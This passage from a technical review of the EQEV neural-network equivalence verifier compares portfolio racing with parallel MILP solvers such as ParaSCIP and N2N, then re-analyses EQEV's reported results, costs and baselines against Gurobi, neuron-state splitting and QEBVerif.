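In EQEV's second tier, the threads of a process run a portfolio, as Marabou's workers can, but they race to solve one sub-problem instead of the whole query and use different solver configurations. A configuration is a set of values for the solver's parameters, such as the rule its linear programming algorithm uses to choose the next step. Even changing only the random seed makes the running time vary, according to Gurobi, the maker of the solver that EQEV uses.

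The following invented times, in seconds, show the effect on four pieces:

| Piece | Configuration A | Configuration B | Configuration C | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| 3 | 900 | 120 | 300 | 120 |
| 4 | 80 | 600 | 110 | 80 |
| **Time until the proof is complete** | **900** | **600** | **400** | **120** |

Each of the three configurations is very slow on a different piece. Using a single configuration for all the pieces, the proof takes between 400 and 900 seconds. Racing all three on each piece takes 120 seconds. The race needs 12 CPUs instead of 4, but it finishes so much earlier that it uses 870 seconds of CPU time in total, compared with 1,090 for configuration A alone.

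Racing can help even without extra CPUs. If three threads share one CPU and each runs at a third of its normal speed, piece 3 takes 360 seconds, still less than the 400 to 900 seconds for a single configuration. Racing c configurations on one CPU saves time only if the configuration that would otherwise run alone takes more than c times as long as the fastest.

On typical problems, a race between seeds saves little time for the number of CPUs it uses. Lodi and Tramontani cite tests on 87 models that compared the default seed with the best of five others. The average time fell from 43.7 to 30.1 seconds for Gurobi and from 50.6 to 29.9 seconds for CPLEX. Running five seeds at once would use five times as many CPUs for a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.7. The reason to use the second tier is to shorten the rare, very slow runs that delay a whole proof.

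Huang and colleagues give another argument for using a portfolio, which is that splitting makes the task harder by requiring a search for several solutions instead of one, while a portfolio leaves the task unchanged. This is true of UNSAT queries but not of SAT queries, where one counterexample in any piece is enough.

Gurobi's documentation page *Distributed Optimization* describes the same arrangement as EQEV's, in which several machines can share the work on one MILP while each also runs solvers concurrently on its own cores. The EQEV paper includes no experiment with the second tier switched off, so evidence that portfolios help in network verification must come from other sources.

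### Automatically built portfolios

In the Leiden University doctoral thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) tested portfolios on two MILP-based verifiers, MIPVerify (by Tjeng and colleagues) and Venus. Venus also prunes the search by analysing how neurons depend on each other. Both verifiers use Gurobi with its default settings.

König first looked for a single configuration that improved average performance, but found none. One candidate solved a query 500 times faster than the default but timed out on another that the default could solve. He therefore used Hydra, a method that builds a portfolio one configuration at a time. Hydra scores each candidate by how much it would improve the existing portfolio, so it can add a candidate that is excellent on a few queries and terrible on the rest. It searched over 62 Gurobi parameters and could add up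 to four configurations, each running on a single thread.

The comparison gave every method the same CPU time per query, 38,400 seconds for MIPVerify and 14,400 for Venus. A portfolio of four therefore had to stop after a quarter of the wall-clock time allowed for a single solver. The table compares the portfolios with Gurobi's default settings. The first network is an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, and mnistnet is a smaller one that is easier to verify. The average CPU time counts each time-out as ten times the limit and leaves out queries that no method solved.

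| Verifier and network | CPUs (default → portfolio) | Time-outs (default → portfolio) | Average CPU seconds (default → portfolio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, robust MNIST network | 1 → 4 | 17.66% → 14.96% | 20,117 → 8,478 |
| MIPVerify, mnistnet | 1 → 2 | 1.57% → 1.38% | 2,969 → 1,844 |
| Venus, robust MNIST network | 1 → 2 | 9.76% → 6.10% | 6,534 → 636 |
| Venus, mnistnet | 2 → 2 | 1.63% → 0.58% | 1,975 → 272 |
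| Venus, ACAS Xu | 2 → 2 | 1.75% → 1.17% | 1,314 → 443 |

The portfolio had fewer time-outs in every row, though by only one query on ACAS Xu. On the robust network, MIPVerify's portfolio solved 378 queries that the single-thread default could not, but it timed out on 108 that the default solved.

The reductions in average CPU time look larger than those in time-outs, partly because of the tenfold penalty. König's headline figure for MIPVerify on the robust network is a speed-up of 4.7, but this compares the portfolio with the default on 32 cores, which did worse than the default on one. Against the default on one core, the speed-up is 2.4. To give Hydra access to all of Gurobi's settings, König switched off Venus's own cutting planes while building the portfolios, and some of the gain for Venus may come from that change.

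The results still support EQEV's basic idea, since a race between complementary configurations beat a single configuration with the same CPU budget. But each portfolio of configurations took 192 hours to build, not counting validation, and for the MNIST networks Hydra trained on 92 queries about the same network that König later tested. This much preparation is more useful for checking one network on thousands of images than for a single hard query.

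Tuning also requires queries that at least some configurations can solve. König could not build a portfolio for MIPVerify on ACAS Xu because the default configuration timed out on more than 80% of the queries, which left too little information to guide the search. The same problem could arise with EQEV's hardest comparisons. One could tune the solver on easier values of δ, where the program is almost identical, but the resulting settings might not suit the hard cases.

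### Fifteen processes on sixteen CPUs

The number of configurations EQEV can race depends on how many CPUs the first tier leaves free. The paper doesn't give the number of threads per process or the time budget, so what follows is inferred from its other figures: 21 machines with 16 CPUs each, K = 14, and 20 property sub-problems.

In the worst case, none of the 20 sub-problems finishes within the budget. Each then runs as 14 pieces plus the unsplit version, which makes 15 processes per sub-problem and 300 in total. That leaves 36 of the 336 CPUs, some of which the coordinator may need. If each sub-problem has its own machine, its 15 processes leave one of the 16 CPUs free. This layout would explain why there are 21 machines, with 20 for the sub-problems and one for the coordinator.

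Running 300 processes leaves few of the 336 CPUs free for a second tier. Two threads per process would mean 600 threads, and four would mean 1,200. The threads would have to share CPUs, and racing them would save time only where running times differ by more than the resulting slowdown.

The cluster also limits memory to 1 GB per CPU, or 16 GB per machine, so each of the 15 processes has slightly more than 1 GB. If a process runs four configurations that each keep their own record of the cases left to search, each configuration has only about 270 MB.

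More CPUs are available when some sub-problems finish early:

| Sub-problems left after T0 | Processes after splitting | CPUs per process |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 150 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 75 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 11.2 |

These figures assume that EQEV can spread the processes over the whole cluster. If the pieces of a sub-problem stay on one machine, as Huang and colleagues intended, each process still has only about one CPU, however many other machines are idle. With five sub-problems left, 80 CPUs would be available and 256 would be idle. Because the messages are so small, spreading the pieces out and running more configurations on each would probably be better.

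The second tier has the most CPUs available before the first split, when there are only 20 processes and each could run 16 configurations on its own machine. After the split, most of these threads would have to stop or share their CPUs with the new pieces. The paper does not state whether the number of threads changes during a run.

The cluster also has several types of CPU. If a hard sub-problem and all its pieces are on a slow machine, the whole proof has to wait for that machine. Spreading the pieces over several machines would also reduce this risk.

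### Scheduling many queries at once

*A Parallel Optimization Method for Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, *Mathematics*, 2024) describes a framework that also organises verification within and across machines, but is meant for a different workload, large batches of queries such as robustness checks on 1,000 images. It can split each query by input range or by neuron state, or leave it whole.

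A coordinator measures the load of each worker as L = αC + βQ, where C is the use of the worker's CPU core, Q reflects the length of its queue, and α and β are fixed weights. The next task goes to the worker with the lowest load, and a worker above a set threshold receives no new tasks. For example, if both weights are 0.5, a worker with C = 0.9 and Q = 0.2 has a load of 0.55, and one with C = 0.4 and Q = 0.8 has a load of 0.6. The next task goes to the first worker, even though its core is busier, because its queue is shorter. Across several machines, the framework adds another level that first chooses a machine and then a core. Like EQEV, it tries to keep the pieces of one query on the same machine.

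Unlike EQEV, Lin and colleagues stop a sub-problem when it reaches its time limit. This suits a large batch, because the worker can move on to another image and one unsolved query matters little. The framework can split the sub-problem further and try again, although Lin and colleagues warn that each retry wastes the time already spent. EQEV has only one query to solve, so once all its sub-problems are running, there is no other work for an idle CPU, and better scheduling alone can't shorten the wait for a slow sub-problem.

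Evidence that the framework works across machines is also limited. Lin and colleagues ran all their experiments on one server with a 16-core CPU and a GPU. They simulated the other machines with Docker containers (isolated environments on the same computer), so the tests did not include real network delays. They report that running times fell by 275% to 759% as they added computing resources. A running time can't fall by more than 100%, so these figures are presumably speed-ups. The figures also combine the effect of the scheduling with that of the extra resources. They leave a version for several real machines to future work.

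## Can a general-purpose parallel MILP solver do the job alone?

When one of EQEV's sub-problems takes much longer than the others, most of the cluster sits idle. A general-purpose parallel MILP solver can avoid this by moving part of the unfinished search from a busy process to an idle one. It needs no information about the neural network, so one could give it the unsplit program and every CPU. The evidence, mostly from other kinds of MILP, shows that these solvers gain far less from hundreds of CPUs than one might hope.

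### Sharing one search tree

Branch and bound keeps a list of open branches, which are sub-problems it has created but not yet solved. In a parallel solver, several CPUs take branches from this list, much as Split-and-Conquer's workers take sub-problems from their queue.

In *Parallel Solvers for Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, Ralphs, Shinano and colleagues (2016) classify solvers partly by how much work they hand out at a time. In some, a CPU receives a single branch, solves its relaxation and returns the two new branches to a common list. This keeps the search in a sensible order but requires constant communication. Most of the more advanced solvers hand out whole subtrees. A process receives one open branch, searches everything below it with an ordinary sequential solver, and gives some branches back when other processes run out of work.

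A solver can also race several configurations on the whole problem, as EQEV does on each sub-problem, or divide the work on a single branch, for example by having several threads look for different kinds of cutting planes. These are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions of the relaxation but no integer ones.

### Why extra CPUs help less and less

A search starts with a single branch, and MILP solvers spend a long time on it, simplifying the program and adding cutting planes to make the rest of the tree smaller. The other CPUs are idle during this time. If the first branch takes 60 seconds and the rest of the search would take 3,000 seconds on one CPU, a run in which 300 CPUs shared the rest perfectly would still take 70 seconds, a speed-up of about 44 instead of 300.

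Ralphs and colleagues conclude that improvements to sequential solvers have somewhat harmed parallel scaling. A solver that needs fewer branches finishes sooner on one CPU but has less work to share. Verification may be an extreme case, since *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) reports that the cutting planes a MILP solver produces before branching can often settle a query with little branching.

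Once there are enough branches, the solver has to keep the load balanced across processes. Search trees are usually lopsided in ways that are hard to predict, and moving branches between processes adds overhead. The linear program for a new branch differs only slightly from the one before it, so a solver can normally start from the previous solution. A process that receives a branch from another process often cannot do this.

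Parallel searches also do work that a sequential search would skip. When a solver finds that a combination of neuron states is impossible, it can discard branches elsewhere in the tree that contain the same combination. A process on another machine may search those branches before it receives this information. Sharing every such finding immediately would reduce this extra work but increase communication.

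CPUs in the same machine can also slow each other down. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) ran verification on a 20-core machine, with a single Gurobi thread per run. Runs took much longer on average with 16 at a time than with 4, even though each had its own core. Competition for memory is a likely reason, and it would affect EQEV's processes too.

### CPLEX with 8 to 64 threads

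In 2017, Cheng and colleagues measured these effects by running CPLEX on local robustness queries (ε = 0.01) for an MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons. They used 8, 16, 24, 32 and 64 threads, on machines with at least as many CPUs as threads.

Solving times fell clearly up to 32 threads, especially for images that took long with few threads. Between 32 and 64 threads, many hardly changed. On some other problems, including networks with 400 hidden neurons, times kept falling at higher thread counts. The paper suggests that extra threads may stop helping once a problem is simple enough, as expected if the search tree has too few branches to keep every thread busy.

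The experiment used only ten test images according to the text, or five according to the graph's caption, and all the threads of a run shared one machine. The same paper also reports that CPLEX solved four harder problems, on highway-driving networks with 70 hidden neurons, in 86 to 2,247 seconds with a parallelism of 360. That probably required several machines, but the paper does not describe the set-up or give times for fewer CPUs, so the speed-up is unknown.

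### ParaSCIP and its coordinator

ParaSCIP is the best-known system for solving one MILP on a large cluster. It combines SCIP, an open-source MILP solver, with UG (Ubiquity Generator), a framework that turns sequential branch-and-bound solvers into parallel ones. One process is the coordinator and every other process runs a copy of SCIP (Shinano, Achterberg and colleagues, 2020, *Solving Previously Unsolved MIP Instances with ParaSCIP on Supercomputers*).

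The coordinator simplifies the program and sends it to all the solvers once. After that, it sends each branch as a list of changed variable bounds, much as EQEV sends only the constraints that differ. Each solver simplifies its branch again before searching it. Sequential SCIP does not repeat the simplification inside its tree, so the parallel version sometimes needs fewer branches.

ParaSCIP can distribute work across the cluster at the start in two ways. In a normal start, each busy solver passes on every second branch it creates until all the solvers have work. In a racing start, every solver begins with the whole problem but uses different settings and a different order of variables and constraints. After a set time, the coordinator picks a winner based on its bound and number of open branches, then distributes those branches among all the solvers. It discards the other trees but keeps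 any solutions they contained. Racing uses CPUs that would otherwise be idle and lowers the risk of starting with a bad tree. EQEV's portfolio instead continues the race until one configuration solves the sub-problem.

During the main part of the search, the coordinator holds a small pool of spare branches for solvers that run out of work. When the pool runs low, it requests more from selected solvers. It tries to collect "heavy" branches, those likely to have a large search below them, because a solver that receives an easy branch will soon be idle again. Near the end, a few solvers often hold most of the remaining work while the rest finish tiny branches almost at once. The coordinator then collects many branches before it distributes any.

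ParaSCIP solved 21 previously unsolved problems from MIPLIB, the standard collection of MILP test problems. The problem that required the most computing, rmine10, took 48 successive jobs over about 75 days of computing, or about 5,660 core-years (one core-year is one core running for a year). Most jobs used between 6,000 and 44,000 cores, and one used 80,000 for 13 hours. Each job resumed from a file saved by the previous one. After the first job, the best solution was within 0.15% of the proven bound, so nearly all the computing went into completing the proof.

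The solvers were idle less than 2% of the time in many of these jobs. The coordinator could therefore keep tens of thousands of processes busy, but a busy process may still be repeating work. The paper doesn't report a speed-up over one CPU, which would have needed thousands of years for the same search.

Seven of the 21 problems needed only 72 cores. Two of these have no solution, which makes them the closest counterpart to an UNSAT query. ParaSCIP proved one infeasible in 77 minutes and the other in almost 12 hours.

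### Speed-ups in newer systems

*N2N* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system with the same division into a coordinator and solvers. Before the search, its coordinator simplifies the program in several ways and keeps the smallest version. It also limits the number of active solvers so that they fit in the machines' memory.

They compared it with ParaSCIP on 50 problems, mostly from MIPLIB, that a single SCIP thread needs 1 to 24 hours and at least 1,000 branches to solve. They used two clusters, one with eight servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors and the other with ten x86 servers. The table gives average speed-ups over one SCIP thread on the same cluster.

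| Processes | N2N, Kunpeng | ParaSCIP, Kunpeng | N2N, x86 | ParaSCIP, x86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 22.5 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 6.1 |

N2N was about twice as fast as ParaSCIP with 1,000 processes, but neither used them efficiently. Increasing the number of processes from 200 to 1,000 made N2N only 16% faster on one cluster and 3% faster on the other. EQEV's 336 CPUs are between those two numbers. The selection of test problems favoured parallel solvers because it left out problems with small search trees.

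N2N's speed-up depends heavily on the sequential solver it uses. When HiGHS, another open-source solver, replaced SCIP, the speed-ups with 1,000 processes were only 4.4 and 3.1. Wang and colleagues point out that HiGHS spends longer on the first branch and searches only about a quarter as many branches as SCIP.

N2N can also make its runs reproducible, which helps with debugging. In an ordinary parallel run, small differences in timing change which branch a solver receives and when a new solution reaches it. N2N's deterministic mode releases a fixed number of tasks and merges their results in order, even if later tasks finish first. On ten problems, this mode achieved speed-ups of 2.5 and 2.8 with 1,000 processes. ParaSCIP's deterministic mode was slower than a single thread.

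*Para-B&B* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a deterministic version of HiGHS for a single machine. Each thread has its own copy of the solver's data and searches a different branch. The threads then wait for each other, combine their results in a fixed order and start another round. To shorten the waits, the program distributes the branches and adjusts the search limits using a machine-learning model's predictions of how long each branch will take.

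On 80 MIPLIB problems, eight threads gave an average speed-up of 2.17, ranging from 1.00 to 5.12. The threads still waited 34.7% of the time on average. Waiting explains only part of the loss, since eight threads working 65% of the time could in principle give a speed-up of about five. Changes in the search explain some of the rest. The number of branches rose from 24,568 to 43,785 on one problem, where the speed-up was 1.84, and fell from 4.4 million to 3.2 million on the problem with the highest speed-up. The paper includes no test without the predictions, so it is unclear how much they help.

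Racing can be competitive with sharing a tree when there are few CPUs. In *Race, Exchange, Improve*, Mexi and Rehfeldt (2026) raced ten SCIP configurations that exchanged solutions and variable bounds but not branches. Their solver, REXI, solved 124 of 233 MIPLIB problems to proven optimality within ten minutes, compared with 95 for SCIP on one thread. REXI solved 115 without exchanging solutions, and still solved 124 without exchanging bounds. A yes-or-no verification query would not benefit from exchanging solutions, because the first solution ends the search. Mexi and Rehfeldt also excluded problems known to have no solution, so their results are not direct evidence about UNSAT queries.

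### A query with nothing to optimise

Most MILP problems ask for the best solution, and parallel solvers rely on this to organise their work. EQEV only asks whether a solution exists. This would weaken ParaSCIP's rule for finding heavy branches, which compares the bound on the objective in one branch with the bound for the whole search:

(branch bound − global bound) / max(|global bound|, 1) < threshold.

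Without an objective, both bounds are 0 for every open branch, so the fraction is always 0. A branch that would take a millisecond to solve therefore counts as heavy, just like one that would take an hour. ParaSCIP breaks such ties in favour of the branch with the fewest changed variable bounds, which is only a rough guide to its size. The racing start has a similar problem, because it could compare the solvers only by their number of open branches.

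One remedy is to use the optimisation form of the query, which maximises the difference between the two networks on one output, and stop once the difference reaches δ. Each branch then has an upper bound on that difference. If δ = 2, the solver can discard a branch with a bound of 1.9, while a branch with a bound of 2.1 is nearly finished and one with 6 probably needs much more work.

If a problem has no objective, N2N first tries SCIP's constraint programming search for a short time. If that fails, some of the solvers in the racing start use the same kind of search. Wang and colleagues count this among the main reasons for N2N's speed. It may help less with neural networks, because constraint programming relies heavily on deductions from each constraint separately, and a constraint on a weighted sum of hundreds of neurons does little to narrow the range of any one of them.

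### Splitting at the outputs or inside the search

EQEV and a parallel MILP solver base their splits on different information:

| | EQEV | Parallel MILP solver |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the split | The property and the bounds on the outputs | Relaxations and the results of earlier branching |
| Variables it can split on | Outputs only | Any integer variable |
| When it splits | At the start and after a time-out | Throughout the search |
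| Response to one hard piece | At most one further split | Moves open branches to idle processes |
| What it needs from the sequential solver | An answer or a time-out | Access to the open branches |

EQEV's advantage is that it removes the "or" in the property before the search begins. A user could get a similar effect from a MILP solver by prioritizing the variables that encode the "or", as Cheng and colleagues did for neurons in the first layers. A parallel solver would then start with roughly the same 20 cases as EQEV and could still rebalance the work afterwards.

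Rebalancing should matter most late in a run, when EQEV has few sub-problems left and can use the spare CPUs only to run additional configurations. A parallel solver could give those CPUs branches from whichever sub-problem turns out to be hardest.

However, EQEV can use any sequential solver, including Gurobi. UG and N2N have to extract open branches from a running solver, and commercial solvers allow only limited access to their internals. According to Zhang and colleagues, commercial solvers are typically 10 to 100 times faster than open-source ones. If that also holds for verification, SCIP on 1,000 processes may be no faster than Gurobi on a few. Gurobi's own distributed mode would avoid this problem, but Huang and colleagues used Gurobi with 20 threads as their baseline instead.

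No one seems to have published a test of ParaSCIP, N2N or a similar distributed solver on verification queries. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) comes closest among work on clusters. It uses MPI to spread many small MILPs over several machines, but each MILP tightens the bounds of a single neuron, and the machines never share a search tree.

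The software for this test is available. Shinano and colleagues state that ParaSCIP's source code comes with the SCIP Optimization Suite, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) still lists UG as a component, although Zhang and colleagues describe UG as proprietary. One could run ParaSCIP on EQEV's queries with the same 336 CPUs, once on the whole program and once on the 20 property sub-problems. Separating the effect of the split from that of the solver would also require running EQEV with SCIP.

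## How much more can be verified with partitioning?

Huang and colleagues tested EQEV on 2,400 queries they had chosen for difficulty, with a limit of 30 minutes each. EQEV solved 924, compared with 179 for Gurobi running on one machine without splitting and 200 for a version of neuron-state splitting that used as many CPUs as EQEV. However, more than half of EQEV's answers were probably counterexamples rather than proofs, and the experiment does not show how much each part of the system contributed.

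### Networks, radii and tolerances

The experiments use four small classifiers for MNIST digits. FC1-100 has one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and FC2-100 has two. CNN1 and CNN2 each have one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at many positions, followed by a layer of ten outputs. CNN1 has four filters and CNN2 has two. PyTorch's default static quantization, which fixes the scales in advance using sample data, produced the integer version of each network.

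Huang and colleagues picked 100 random test images and checked local δ-equivalence around each one, for radii of 4, 8 and 12 and for δ = 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3. Even the largest radius, 12 grey levels, is less than 5% of the pixel range. The values of δ are close to the largest difference between the networks, so for most images the answer switches from SAT to UNSAT near these values. This makes the queries hard, because a much smaller δ would leave many counterexamples to find and a much larger one would allow a proof with a loose relaxation.

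The comparison with other parallel methods covers only FC1-100 and FC2-100, because a full set of experiments would have taken too long, even on more than 300 CPUs. Gurobi ran with 20 threads, since many of the cluster's machines have no more than 20 CPUs. EQEV and neuron-state splitting both used 336 CPUs.

The table shows how many of the 100 images each method solved. Each cell lists EQEV first, then Gurobi, then neuron-state splitting.

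| Network and radius | δ = 1.7 | δ = 1.9 | δ = 2.1 | δ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1-100, radius 4 | 64 / 3 / 0 | 39 / 14 / 15 | 75 / 54 / 54 | 94 / 82 / 84 |
| FC1-100, radius 8 | 73 / 1 / 3 | 18 / 1 / 1 | 21 / 2 / 0 | 27 / 7 / 0 |
| FC1-100, radius 12 | 73 / 0 / 3 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| FC2-100, radius 4 | 65 / 1 / 8 | 38 / 0 / 2 | 27 / 0 / 1 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| FC2-100, radius 8 | 77 / 2 / 14 | 48 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
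| FC2-100, radius 12 | 77 / 10 / 13 | 48 / 1 / 1 | 12 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

EQEV solved the most queries in 23 of the 24 settings. In the remaining setting, FC1-100 at radius 12 with δ = 2.3, no method solved any. Excluding the first row, which is much easier than the rest, EQEV solved 652 of 2,000 queries, neuron-state splitting solved 47 and Gurobi solved 26.

The paper reports no repeated runs, and the cluster has several types of CPU, so a difference as small as 94 against 84 could be partly luck, but one as large as 77 against 13 could not.

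The 30-minute limit also affects the counts. In every row but the first, the queries that EQEV solved took between about 630 and 1,470 seconds on average, depending on the setting. Because EQEV solved so many queries late, a longer limit would probably have let it solve more, and the same may be true of the other methods.

### How many of the answers are proofs?

The counts in the table include both proofs (UNSAT) and counterexamples (SAT). One can estimate the number of each by comparing the columns. If two networks are equivalent for δ = 1.7, they are also equivalent for δ = 2.3, and the second proof should be easier because the tolerance is larger. Conversely, any counterexample for δ = 2.3 is also a counterexample for δ = 1.7.

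For FC2-100 at radius 12, EQEV solved 77 queries at δ = 1.7 but only 3 at δ = 2.3. EQEV should be able to prove at δ = 2.3 any equivalence it proved at δ = 1.7, so at least about 74 of the 77 answers must be counterexamples. For FC1-100 at radius 4, Gurobi solved 3 queries at δ = 1.7 and 82 at δ = 2.3, so nearly all of the 82 answers must be proofs.

Applying the same reasoning to every row suggests that at least 513 of EQEV's 924 answers were counterexamples. This figure is rough because it assumes that Huang and colleagues used the same 100 images for every δ, and that EQEV never fails on an easier version of a query it has solved. Solving times are erratic, so the second assumption can fail for individual images, but it probably doesn't fail for hundreds of them.

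EQEV's advantage is largest where counterexamples dominate. At δ = 1.7, it solved 429 of 600 queries and Gurobi solved 17. At δ = 2.3, EQEV solved 141 and Gurobi solved 89.

Finding a counterexample doesn't require an exact method. Tjeng and colleagues' gradient-based attack found most of the counterexamples to robustness on their MNIST network, and a similar attack could look for inputs on which the original and quantized networks disagree. The rounding steps have no useful gradient, so the attack would need some approximation, but it could check each candidate by running both networks. Huang and colleagues don't compare EQEV with such an attack, which might have found some of the same counterexamples with a tiny fraction of the computation.

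Only an exact or otherwise sound method can provide a proof, but the gain in proofs is harder to measure. The clearest evidence comes from FC1-100 at radius 8, where EQEV solved 18 queries at δ = 1.9 and 27 at δ = 2.3. By the same reasoning, at least nine of the 27 must be proofs, while Gurobi solved only seven queries in total at δ = 2.3.

### Easier values of δ

Further from the switch, EQEV often solves every query. Huang and colleagues list the following examples, each with 100 images per radius:

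| Network | δ | Radius | All answers | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1-100 | 1 | 4, 8 and 12 | SAT | Up to 4,000 |
| FC1-100 | 3 | 4 | UNSAT | 2,633 |
| FC2-100 | 1 | 4 | SAT | 17,955 |
| FC2-100 | 1 | 12 | SAT | 11,715 |
| CNN1 | 1 | 4, 8 and 12 | SAT | Up to 2,000 |
| CNN1 | 3 | 4 | UNSAT | 1,432 |

For FC1-100 at radius 4, these results show that the largest difference between the two networks is at least 1 but below 3 around every image. A proof at δ = 3 took 26 seconds on average. Such a proof guarantees that both networks give the same label only if the winning score leads every other score by at least 6.

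Combining the two tables shows how the difficulty changes with δ. For FC1-100 at radius 4, the number of images that EQEV left undecided was:

| δ | 1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 36 | 61 | 25 | 6 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues expect this pattern for every network, because the queries are easy when δ is very small or very large. For FC2-100, however, the number of undecided images is still rising at δ = 2.3 for all three radii, reaching 92, 91 and 97. The hardest values of δ for this network may therefore lie above the tested range. None of the examples with easy proofs involves FC2-100 or a radius above 4, so it's unclear how large δ must be before EQEV can prove equivalence in those cases.

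### What the answers cost

A query that times out uses 168 CPU-hours with EQEV, which occupies 336 CPUs for half an hour, and 10 CPU-hours with Gurobi. Altogether, the 2,400 queries occupied EQEV's 336 CPUs for about 39 days.

The next table shows each method's total running time multiplied by its number of CPUs. These are CPU-hours reserved, and some of the CPUs would have been idle for part of that time.

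| | Gurobi | Neuron-state splitting | EQEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 20 | 336 | 336 |
| CPU-hours, all queries | 22,400 | 373,000 | 318,000 |
| CPU-hours per solved query | 125 | 1,870 | 344 |
| The same without FC1-100 at radius 4 | 762 | 7,010 | 440 |

Over all the queries, Gurobi used about a third as many CPU-hours per solved query as EQEV. Most of the queries Gurobi solved were on FC1-100 at radius 4, where one machine was often enough and most of EQEV's CPUs added little. For that network and radius, at δ = 2.3, Gurobi solved 82 queries in an average of 82 seconds each, and EQEV solved 94 in an average of 76 seconds each.

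On the harder queries, EQEV needed fewer CPU-hours per answer than Gurobi. Parallel MILP solvers usually become less efficient as the number of CPUs grows, as the speed-ups of ParaSCIP and N2N showed, so this result suggests that EQEV's design helped in addition to the extra hardware. But Gurobi's figure of 762 is based on only 26 solved queries and depends on the 30-minute limit. Gurobi could have worked on a query for 8.4 hours with the CPU time of one EQEV time-out, and Huang and colleagues do not test how many queries it would solve in that time.

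The better choice also depends on the number of queries. Someone with 100 images to check could run 16 copies of Gurobi on the same cluster, each using 20 threads on a different image. EQEV is more useful when someone needs a quick answer to a single hard query.

How the Gurobi baseline used its threads is also somewhat unclear. Huang and colleagues say the threads ran different configurations on the same unsplit program, which would make the baseline a portfolio. By default, though, Gurobi's threads share one search tree, and the paper does not list the settings. The results could therefore show the limits of either approach.

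The paper also contains no measurements with different numbers of CPUs. Running EQEV on 20 CPUs would have been especially informative because it would have compared the two methods on equal hardware. If EQEV had still solved far more queries than Gurobi, the splitting would clearly be responsible. Measurements from 20 to 336 CPUs would also have shown whether the last hundred CPUs made any difference.

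### The neuron-state baseline

On equal hardware, EQEV solved more than four times as many queries as neuron-state splitting. Neuron-state splitting did hardly better than Gurobi, even with 17 times as many CPUs, although it had clearly helped on image networks in the 2020 experiments with Split-and-Conquer.

Wu and colleagues' program supported neither quantized networks nor the cluster, so Huang and colleagues wrote a similar one based on the 2020 paper. They do not report how they chose its time budget or the number of pieces per split. These settings matter a great deal, and values that suited ReLU networks in 2020 may work poorly for mixed-integer programs with two networks and rounding. The original program also relied on preprocessing and on rules for which state to try first, and Huang and colleagues do not say whether their version includes them.

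Even if the baseline is a good one, it differs from EQEV in several ways. Besides splitting on neurons, it restarts sub-problems that time out. Huang and colleagues also credit EQEV's lead partly to running several configurations on each sub-problem, which suggests that the baseline ran only one. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

Changing one feature at a time would separate their effects. For example, neuron-state splitting could keep its timed-out sub-problems running, as EQEV does. EQEV could also run with only the 20 property sub-problems, or with a single configuration per process. Huang and colleagues note that their experiments already took a lot of computing time, but a few of these tests in one setting would have added little by comparison. At δ = 1.7 on FC2-100 with radius 12, EQEV took about 27 hours to process a full set of 100 images.

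Three of the baseline's printed running times are also impossible. With 100 queries and a limit of 1,800 seconds each, no total can exceed 180,000 seconds, but the paper gives 1,751,472, 1,570,525 and 1,571,382. A missing decimal point would explain all three. In the first case, 97 time-outs account for 174,600 seconds, so a corrected total of 175,147.2 would leave 547 seconds for the three solved queries. The other two totals also become plausible with this correction, and the CPU-hours above assume it. These errors do not affect the numbers of solved queries.

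### EQEV and QEBVerif

Huang and colleagues also compared EQEV with QEBVerif, the earlier difference-tracking tool. They extended QEBVerif to check all ten outputs and ran its solver with 20 threads. The table shows how many of 100 queries each tool left unsolved on a network with the same structure as FC2-100, and it lists QEBVerif first and EQEV second.

| | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
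| δ = 1.7 | 85 / 35 | 86 / 23 | 88 / 23 |
| δ = 1.9 | 79 / 62 | 90 / 52 | 89 / 52 |
| δ = 2.1 | 71 / 73 | 91 / 81 | 93 / 88 |
| δ = 2.3 | 62 / 92 | 94 / 91 | 93 / 97 |

EQEV left fewer queries unsolved than QEBVerif in nine of the twelve settings, often by a wide margin. QEBVerif did better in the other three, including radius 4 with δ = 2.3, where it left 62 unsolved and EQEV left 92.

These numbers are weak evidence of which tool is better, because the two did not work on the same problem. The networks had the same shape but different weights and quantization schemes. Their inputs ranged from −1 to 1 for EQEV and from 0 to 1 for QEBVerif. A δ close to the largest difference for one pair of networks may be far from it for the other. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison rough. EQEV also had 17 times as many CPUs.

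In their table, QEBVerif solved 179 of the 1,200 queries, and interval analysis accounts for only 69 of these, all at radius 4. The other 110 apparently came from the MILP stage, including all 76 at radii 8 and 12. These figures contradict their statement that QEBVerif solved almost nothing beyond what its interval analysis settled within five seconds. Zhang and colleagues, who developed QEBVerif, also report that the MILP stage verified many queries on which interval analysis had failed.

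The 69 queries still support part of the argument for tracking differences. QEBVerif solved them in seconds on one machine, whereas EQEV's interval analysis settled none of its own queries. Since the networks and their differences were not the same, QEBVerif may have done better because its analysis is better or because its queries were easier. Running both analyses on the same PyTorch networks would show which, but QEBVerif would first have to support PyTorch's scales and zero points.

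Zhang and colleagues also tested larger networks than the EQEV paper did, with up to 4,890 neurons and 4 to 10 bits per number, but their queries were simpler. EQEV's contribution is therefore to handle a realistic quantization scheme and a stricter property, not larger networks.

### Every possible image

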